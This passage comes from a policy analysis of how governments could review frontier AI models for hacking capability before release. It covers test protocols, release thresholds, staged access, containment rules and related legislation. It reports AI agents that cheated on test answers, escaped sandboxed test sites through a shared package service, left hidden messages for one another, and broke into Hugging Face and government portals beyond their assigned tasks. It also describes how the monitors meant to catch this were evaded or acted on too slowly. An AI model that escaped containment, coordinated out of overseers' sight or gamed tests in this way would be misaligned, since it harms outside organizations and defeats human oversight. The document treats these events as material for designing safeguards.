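Fifty-nine runs of Zero Energy would cost a manageable $25,000 or so at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per run, though failed runs might cost more. Running them one after another at the model's median speed would take 105 days, so the reviewer would need to run multiple copies of the network at once to finish within 30 days.

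Even a 5% success rate can be serious if an attacker can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an alert security team would learn from the first few.

More runs on the same network also can't show how the model would do on a different one. Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are strong evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about hospitals. AISI partly accounts for this in its time horizons by recalculating them many times with different samples of both tasks and runs, but there is little to sample when there are only a few ranges. A reviewer with money for 60 runs would usually learn more from ten runs on each of six networks than from 60 on one.

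### A protocol that two agencies could follow

CAISI and AISI have already tested models together, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their report on OpenAI's o1 model, published under CAISI's old name (US AISI, 2024), has sections on the software around the model, the number of attempts and the presentation of uncertainty. Many other evaluations are harder to repeat. In its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

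Whoever writes the protocol, it would have to fix at least these points before testing begins:

- The exact version of the model, and which tests run with safeguards on, off or both.
- The test networks, including the date of their latest patches, the protections switched on, any defenders and the attacker's starting position. The agencies should share the same software image, because a written description of Zero Energy would not have included its configuration mistake.
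- The token budget, time limit, scaffolding, tools and internet access.
- The full text of the instructions. One added sentence about scope cut GPT-6 Astra's attacks from 52% to 8%.
- The number of attempts and the rule for stopping. AISI's optstop tool can end a test once its estimate is precise enough, which saves money, but testers who stop when they like the result will get a biased one.
- What counts as success, cheating or an invalid run. An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy. Counted as a failure, it would lower the score from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12, and the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%.
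- Who grades the runs. AISI used AI judges for its supply-chain study and had people check them, so a second agency would need the same grading instructions and a sample of graded runs.

To measure uplift, the protocol would also have to specify the participants' skills, the tools each group may use, the time allowed and the smallest effect worth detecting. NIST could settle many of these choices in the final version of its uplift guide, at least for agencies that agree to follow it.

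The tasks can stay secret, and the threshold can stay classified. Two agencies could exchange the tasks privately, or each could build hidden tasks to a common specification. If they built separate sets, they would first need to run an older model on both to check that one set wasn't much harder than the other.

Even a perfect protocol won't guarantee that the agencies get identical scores. If a model's true success rate on a range is 50% and each agency makes ten attempts, their results will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. One might report four successes and the other seven, even if neither made a mistake. The protocol should therefore have them compare intervals instead of single scores, and combine their runs when the conditions were the same.

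## Turning test results into a release decision

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would presumably get similar hacking scores with their safeguards off. Anthropic still sold only Fable to the public. A capability score alone can't settle a release decision, which also depends on the safeguards, the users, what attackers can already get elsewhere, and how far along defenders are with their repairs.

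A reviewer needs a rule for turning these facts into a release decision. There are four main candidates, and most company policies mix them.

### A fixed capability threshold

The simplest rule is to stop or restrict every model that scores above a set level with its safeguards off. Whoever wants to restrict the model normally has to prove that it exceeds that level, and a few successful attacks may be enough to prove it.

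Requiring stricter controls when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than when it has confirmed one, reverses the burden of proof. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the top cyber level in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Under a rule that required proof, the paused work could have continued under the old controls for another three and a half weeks.

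Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", its lower cyber level, in February 2026, and seven months later it had one at "Critical". A law banning the release of any model at the High level would have stopped GPT-5.6 as well as Astra, regardless of their safeguards. Legislators could keep raising the threshold as models improve, but then they would in effect be comparing each new model with the previous ones.

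### Capability net of safeguards

A reviewer can instead judge what people could do with the model once its safeguards are on. OpenAI says that under its original 2023 framework, it scored each model after adding safeguards and could release it only if the score was "medium" or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the lower grades. A model at the High level can now be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

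The burden of proof falls on the developer, which built the safeguards and knows how they work. Under the 2025 framework, it can make three kinds of claim about misuse, each of which needs different evidence. It can use jailbreak tests to argue that malicious users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, response times to argue that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or customer checks to argue that the people with access won't misuse it.

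OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch those, so a reviewer would need to know what share of forbidden requests all the safeguards stop together.

Safeguards can also stop working after a favorable review if someone finds a new jailbreak or steals the weights. And "sufficiently" has no agreed meaning. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

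### Marginal risk

Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by showing that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what attackers can already do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning, treating the added risk of a Google release as likely to be low if other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards.

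Evidence for comparing a model with its competitors comes from running the same tests on each and comparing their safeguards. A developer that wants the comparison to count in its favor should have to prove it. This is difficult because the developer can buy access to a rival's model but can't see how the rival monitors its customers. A government tester with access to several companies' systems could make a better comparison.

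A model also counts as "available" only if attackers can get it. More than 100 organizations had Mythos in the spring of 2026, but a criminal couldn't simply subscribe to it.

The main weakness of comparing each new model with the best one already on sale is that small increases add up. Suppose a reviewer clears any model that raises criminals' chance of breaking into a typical hospital by no more than three percentage points over that model. Ten models in a row could pass and together raise the chance by 30 points.

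OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit this problem. OpenAI will relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if it confirms what the competitor did, judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change and stays stricter than the competitor. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from the board and from an independent trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model's absolute risk is significant.

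These are promises by companies that profit from releases. A government reviewer could add a firmer limit by also measuring every model against a fixed baseline. Google already defines its cyber level relative to a world without generative AI.

### A safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. When a safety case is used for an AI model, the developer has the whole burden of proof, and the reviewer can hold up its release simply because the argument is unconvincing.

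Google requires a safety case before it widely releases a model that has reached Google's cyber capability level. Anthropic applies a similar standard to non-cyber dangers, requiring a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

For a cyber case, a developer could start from threat scenarios like those recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each scenario specifies the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The developer might describe a ransomware gang attacking a regional hospital and identify the steps where the model would help the gang most. It would then present evidence that the safeguards would block one of those steps, or that staff would close the gang's account in time.

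Safety cases fail when the people writing them assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to assume the same about its model. It may also leave out a scenario in which it can't show that the model is safe.

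Google's own governance body decides whether the case is good enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticized this reliance on internal judgment. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

It would probably work best to use a capability threshold to select models for review and a safety case to decide whether to release the few that exceed it. The reviewer should write the threat scenarios and run some of the tests itself. The developer's argument could include marginal risk, with a limit on the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

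### Could a government adopt the companies' cyber levels?

| Developer | Level | What the model can do | What the developer's policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Adequate safeguards before release, and tighter security during development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which must then apply during development too |
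| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case before wide release, and stronger protection of the weights |
| Anthropic | No cyber level in its table of thresholds | Not defined | General risk reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's lack of a formal threshold is surprising, because it held back Mythos Preview over its hacking ability three months before issuing this version of its policy. A company can evidently be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to hold it to.

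Governments have already borrowed from these policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

Copying the levels themselves would be harder. OpenAI's definition of Critical is the closest to being testable, but a regulator would have to define "many" and "well-protected". For example, it could list 20 fully patched products and rate a model Critical if it produces working attacks on at least five of them without human help. Google's definition depends on an estimate of future harm, so two honest reviewers could test the same model and disagree about whether it reaches the level.

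The companies also set a very high threshold for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Act's thresholds, such as $1 billion in property damage, are far lower. OpenAI says it also works on lesser harms, but a government that copied its definition could overlook an attack that caused $50 billion in damage.

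A company can also change its rules, and it decides whether it has followed them. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising that update on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI had paused some Astra work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether that satisfied the framework's call for a halt depends on when OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge that.

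A government could still use OpenAI's two levels as a first draft. It would need to add numerical thresholds, publish them and take the final judgment away from the developer.

### Restricted and staged release

Reviewers usually have options between a full release and none. They can limit who gets the model or what it will do for them, and set how long those limits last.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing initially limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations so that they could repair their systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. The public had to wait until Fable 5 was released in June. But a longer partner list is harder to control, as officials found when they learned of about 50 organizations they hadn't approved.

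OpenAI mainly limited what Astra would do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the advanced cyber features would go only to a small group of testers. The general release began on September 3. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version that refuses more requests. A monitoring system also checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this takes a lot of computing power. In August, the company had estimated that monitoring its internal work added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

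OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Many defenders had already complained that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A filter can't easily avoid blocking legitimate work, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask for a working exploit for the same flaw. A developer that wants to help only the hospital has to know who is asking.

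OpenAI therefore limits both what its models will do and who can use them. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier access program had verified thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams by May. That is far more users than Glasswing has, so more defenders can fix flaws, but each additional user also has an account that an attacker could steal.

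In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few Daybreak Red customers. The company said the model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It had reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. A model like this shouldn't go to the public while most of those flaws remain open, but the few customers who have it can't fix the kernel on every server.

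Staged release works best when each stage has a condition for moving to the next. A reviewer might let a company expand access to a model from 50 partners to 500 once the first group has reported the flaws it found and nobody has leaked access. Without such conditions, a temporary limit can last indefinitely or end whenever the company wants to launch.

### A hypothetical example of how long to wait

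The best length for a hold depends on how fast defenders patch flaws. Suppose a new model can exploit 1,000 existing flaws, and defenders start work on the first day and patch 10% of the remaining flaws each week. The share still open after *t* days is 0.9^(*t*/7), which is about 64% after 30 days and 26% after 90.

Fewer flaws get closed with each extra month: about 36% in the first 30 days, about 23% in the next 30, and about 15% in the last 30.

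If another company releases a model with the same ability but weak safeguards at the end of week six, attackers can use it to exploit every flaw that is still unpatched, whether or not the reviewer is holding back the original model.

| Length of hold | Flaws open when attackers first get the ability, no rival | The same, with a rival after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 64% | 64% |
| 42 days | 53% | 53% |
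| 60 days | 41% | 53% |
| 90 days | 26% | 53% |

Extending the hold from 30 days to 90 protects another 38% of the flaws without the rival, but only another 11% with it. With the rival, the hold does harm from week seven, because attackers have a capable model and most defenders don't. The reviewer should then end the hold, or at least give the model to many more defenders.

A reviewer can allow for uncertainty about when a rival will release its model. If a rival has a 10% chance of appearing each week, the expected benefit of the thirteenth week of a hold falls from 2.8% of the original flaws to 0.8%. The reviewer should end the hold once the drawbacks of another week outweigh its expected benefit.

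Faster patching can replace a longer hold. If defenders patched 20% of the open flaws each week, 38% would remain after 30 days. At the slower rate, they would need about 64 days to reach 38%.

Real repairs are less regular, because defenders fix the easy systems first and some owners never install the patch. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* points out that a report of a flaw protects no one until the fix gets "into production".

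The calculation also assumes that repairs begin on the first day. If officials use their 30-day head start without telling defenders about the flaws they find, all 1,000 will still be open on day 30. Defenders would then need until day 60 to fix 64% of them.

### Deadlines and the costs of the two errors

A reviewer may reach the deadline without an answer, because a few failed test attacks don't prove that a model is safe. The law has to specify whether the developer can then release the model. Gottheimer's bill would allow this. The FDA, by contrast, keeps a new drug off the market even if the agency misses its target date.

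OpenAI uses a cautious default internally. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably broken an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. That makes sense because a false alarm wastes some computing time, while a missed one could lead to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Holding a finished model back from the public is a much bigger loss than wasted computing time, so the same default may not suit a release review.

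The reviewer should compare the expected loss from clearing a model with the expected loss from holding it. Let *C* be the loss from clearing a dangerous model, *H* the loss from holding a safe one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Clearing the model has an expected loss of *pC*, and holding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*, so the reviewer should hold it if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *C*).

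Suppose a wrong clearance would cost $10 billion and an unnecessary one-month hold would cost $500 million. The reviewer should hold any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If vetted defenders can use the model in the meantime, the hold might cost only $100 million, and even a 1% chance would justify it. But if a rival has released an equally capable model, wrongly clearing this one might add only $1 billion in damage. If a hold would still cost $500 million, the reviewer should hold the model only if the chance of danger is above about 33%.

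No agency will know these figures precisely, and the estimates will be easy to manipulate. Companies will exaggerate the harm from a delay, while security officials will exaggerate the harm from an attack. Still, writing the numbers down would let a court or a congressional committee see what the decision depended on.

Extending a hold is worthwhile only if more testing could reduce the uncertainty or more patching could reduce the damage. If the reviewer expects neither, another month only adds to the drawbacks of delaying release.

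If the deadline passed without a finding on a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, a restricted release would be a better default than a full release or an indefinite hold. Vetted defenders would automatically get the model with its safeguards on, and the public would get it on a fixed later date unless the agency gave written reasons to withhold it. Officials then couldn't block a model by doing nothing, and a developer would gain little by answering questions slowly, since most of its customers would still be waiting.

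## What a pre-release review does not reach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI model behind most of the attack would not have gone through a release review, because OpenAI built it for internal research and did not plan to release it. Release reviews also miss models that foreign developers publish for anyone to download and changes developers make to a model after launch.

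### Attacks during training and testing

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, using computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, used the service to reach the internet, and left messages there for other agents. They then searched Hugging Face for answers to the test.

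Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Officials had examined GPT-5.6 before its public launch on July 9, but OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found in an experiment that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A reviewer who tested only the finished product could have accurately reported that it rarely attacks outside systems, but the same model could still have attacked Hugging Face from a test site.

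OpenAI had several warnings. Agents started leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They repaired it and resumed the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI did not notice the larger intrusion until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

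On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organizations during tests that the company had misconfigured, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious package from Mythos 5 on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

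On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending, not during a hacking test. It had first failed to get non-public data from another government institute, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

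Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes similar cases on American government sites. OpenAI's agents used developer credentials they found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. Transluce, an AI evaluator, also found that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. These agents were working on ordinary research questions, so containment rules that covered only hacking tests would not have applied to them.

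### When oversight should begin

Congress could require approval before a developer trains a model, but at that stage nobody knows how good the model will be at hacking. It could instead require approval before internal use, but the developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, which is how the attack on Hugging Face started. Reviewers would also have too many models to examine. In May and June, OpenAI began training multiple research models that it did not intend to release.

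It would make more sense to set rules for how developers contain and monitor powerful models, starting when a model first gets tools during training. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

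A monitor is also of little use if nobody stops the run promptly. On September 20, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor caught it after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. The company then halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

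The government should at least know that these internal models exist. Developers could notify CAISI when one passes the hacking threshold for covered models. Officials could then examine the model while the company continued to use it under the containment rules, since a hold on release would achieve nothing for a model that will never be sold.

### Rules for test sites

NIST is the best body to write the containment rules, with help from NSA and CISA. The three agencies have already published voluntary practices for incidents during training. The summer's incidents suggest some more specific requirements:

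- A test site should have at least two independent barriers between a model and the internet. OpenAI adopted this after September, so that either barrier alone would have prevented the incident.
- Any service that many agents share counts as a possible way out, and as a possible way for them to communicate.
- Agents should be able to report that a task is impossible and stop. About 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board during the Hugging Face attack came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.
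- A named person must have the authority to stop a run, and someone else must approve restarting it.

Strict containment makes some tests less realistic. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on in one cyber test, with OpenAI's misuse classifiers off. OpenAI lists that test among the incidents in which its models reached the public internet from other organizations' test sites. AISI could have supplied copies of common tools on a closed network instead. That would have made the test slightly less realistic but slightly easier to contain, which seems worthwhile for models this capable.

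That incident also shows why the rules have to cover government sites. CAISI and NSA test the same models, often with safeguards off, and an agency should not be the only inspector of its own site. The United States already follows this principle with dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that hold them, including federal ones, must register, accept inspections and report accidental releases. After staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax in 2014, inspectors from the Agriculture Department investigated.

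CISA could do the same for AI test sites at companies and civilian agencies, since its teams already test network defenses. CISA would need a new law to inspect a company without permission. NSA's sites would need cleared inspectors from outside the agency.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and even without that exemption, no American agency could make a Chinese developer delay a release. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, the Los Angeles Times reports. Either government could use that agreement to warn the other about a model, but the reported terms don't commit either to holding one back.

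Delaying a closed model's release can protect defenders only until attackers can download a similarly capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, less than the six to nine months Sacks described.

Defenders can still do a lot in four months. If they patch 10% of the remaining flaws each week, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 16% will still be open after four months and 4% after seven. If the government spends the first month alone with the model and tells nobody what it finds, those figures rise to 25% and 6%. The lost month matters more if the Chinese developers are quick.

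One weakness of the estimate is that AISI measured the gap on test tasks, and the gap might be wider against well-defended networks. A hold could also slow the Chinese developers that rely on distilling American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November report by two House committee chairmen, which says that federal investigators found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts for distillation. These developers can't copy a model's answers while it is closed to the public, although they could still try to get access through a trusted partner.

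OpenAI expects open-source models to match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face attack soon. GPT-5.6 went on sale on July 9, so by AISI's estimate, a downloadable model with similar hacking skill should appear between early November 2026 and early February 2027. Anyone could run it without OpenAI's monitors.

CAISI is the best body to test these models. It doesn't need the developer's permission once the weights are public, and it has already examined models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. It should test each model within days of publication and tell CISA which attacks the model makes easier, so that CISA can move the relevant patches up its list. For private companies to benefit, the White House would have to let CAISI resume publishing its results.

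American developers of open-weight models can be asked to wait for a review before publication. That review matters more for them than for closed developers because they can't recall the weights once they publish them. They would object that their Chinese competitors face no such delay. A reasonable compromise is to review an American open-weight model only if it is clearly better at hacking than the best model anyone can already download. Most models would then be released without a wait, and only the few that gave attackers something new would be delayed.

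### The China FIREWALL Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on October 1. The bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. In September, New Jersey 101.5 described it as a ban on federal use of any Chinese-developed model. If MeriTalk's narrower account is right, the bill would not cover closed Chinese models, which would be a strange gap. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

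The House report goes further and recommends a ban in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. American companies have a lot to lose from broad bans. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that 60% of its American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from Moonshot.

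Uren finds the House report vague about the security risks of using these models, and prefers its proposal to support American open-weight models. That support would give companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers. It would also mean more American models that nobody can withdraw, so reviewing them before publication would matter more.

A procurement ban does little to address offensive capability. It may protect an agency from hidden flaws in a Chinese model, but a criminal who wants to attack that agency can download the same model. The bill would therefore be a poor substitute for testing, though it would be a useful rule for federal buyers.

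### Changes after a launch

A model can become more dangerous after a favorable review, sometimes without any change to the model itself. If Gottheimer's American AI Security Act passed, the Commerce Department would have to define the "substantial modifications" that require a new review, and this list would be a sensible start.

| What changes | Why the first review may no longer hold | Response |
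|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A later version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on industrial controls that the earlier one had failed | Repeat a sample of the hacking tests, and hold a full review if the scores clearly rise |
| Its tools, instructions or surrounding software | ChatGPT's normal setup made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely | Repeat the tests of whether it stays within its authorized scope |
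| Its safeguards or its customers | Weaker filters or looser identity checks let more people use the same hacking skill | Review the safeguards again before the change |
| A new jailbreak | Attackers may get abilities that the safeguards had blocked, as officials feared with Fable 5 | Rerun the hacking tests using the jailbreak, within days |
| Stolen weights | The thief can run the model with no safeguards at all | Warn defenders and speed up repairs, since a new review can't undo the theft |

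The reviewer should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. If the reviewer compares each update only with the previous one, a developer could make twenty small improvements without ever triggering another review.

Most updates should not have to wait for a new review. Since 2022, US law has let medical device makers agree on future changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application. An AI developer could similarly agree with the reviewer on the tests it will run before each update and the scores that would require another review. A fix that only strengthens a safeguard should go out at once, with a report to the reviewer afterwards.

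CAISI is well suited to repeating the tests, because it can run unclassified ones quickly and keep the earlier results for comparison. NSA would have to repeat any tests that use its classified benchmark.

### Who hears about incidents

A reviewer can reopen a case only if it learns that something has gone wrong. In 2026, outsiders often discovered problems before the developer disclosed them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A few days later, independent researchers identified at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had apparently reached without authorization, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached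 at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

CTech reports that OpenAI acknowledged there is no established standard for what a developer should disclose in such cases. OpenAI has since introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing them, and Mediafax reports that the company has notified dozens of affected organizations.

The Medicare case shows where the delays occur. OpenAI had documented the break-in by August 12, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian government 29 days later. The message went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

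If a rule like the Frontier Act's 72-hour deadline had covered this incident and started on August 12, the warning would have come 26 days earlier. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a deadline that starts when the developer discovers a breach gives the developer no reason to look harder for one. To shorten that period, the containment rules would also have to require monitoring.

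CISA is well placed to receive these reports. Victims will have to report to it once its delayed rule takes effect, and Congress could put a similar duty on developers. CISA could then match a hospital's report of a strange intrusion with a developer's report of an agent that escaped. It should pass the reports on to CAISI, which could decide whether the model needs another test. If the affected organization is abroad, CISA should also pass them to that country's government. Those sending and receiving the reports each need a contact who is available at night.

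Serious cases also need an investigator with a right to see the company's records. OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the July 7 to 13 events of the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how the company manages its tests. Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, complained to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

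The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for investigating AI incidents. It investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it doesn't regulate airlines, so it has less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes. None of the main bills would create an equivalent for AI. Until one exists, CISA could lead investigations with CAISI's help, but CISA would need subpoena power over developers.

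### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The company that deploys an agent usually decides which accounts it can use and what it may do. A reviewer who tested the underlying model months earlier could not have examined those choices. Employees and software vendors can also start agents on a company's network without telling the network's administrators.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September to deal with this. Under the bill, NIST would write guidelines on how an organization can keep a continuous inventory of its agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them, and revoke their access at any time, according to the Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The guidelines would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

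The bill would give NIST a year to finish the standards for AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, and CISA would help civilian agencies apply them. National Law Review describes a voluntary program on agent standards that NIST already has, so the bill would mainly add a deadline and the government's purchasing power.

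The monitoring and logs would probably do more good than the identity checks. A website could use a verified identity to admit an honest company's shopping agent and turn away unknown ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and OpenAI already knew who had built them. Better logs might have helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack, and quick revocation might have helped OpenAI stop it. Congress should specify that the guidelines apply to a developer's own training and test runs, where the worst incidents began, because this is unclear.

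The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell network security or internet domain services and could profit from its standards. Infoblox praised building agent identification on the domain name system, which is central to its business. That commercial interest is no reason to reject the approach, which may well be the cheapest, but NIST should test it against alternatives before recommending it.

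Senator Mark Warner has proposed a larger role for the Federal Trade Commission. A June summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) describes a commission registry of trusted agents, with power to act quickly against products that violate consumers' trust. NIST would identify technical standards. Through the registry, the commission could remove a bad product from the market, which NIST can't do. But it would also have to keep track of thousands of products that change every few weeks, and people running agents on downloaded models would have no reason to register them.

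The Stop Rogue AI Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. In November, Gottheimer named accountability for rogue agents as one area where the next Congress could legislate, so he will probably try again.
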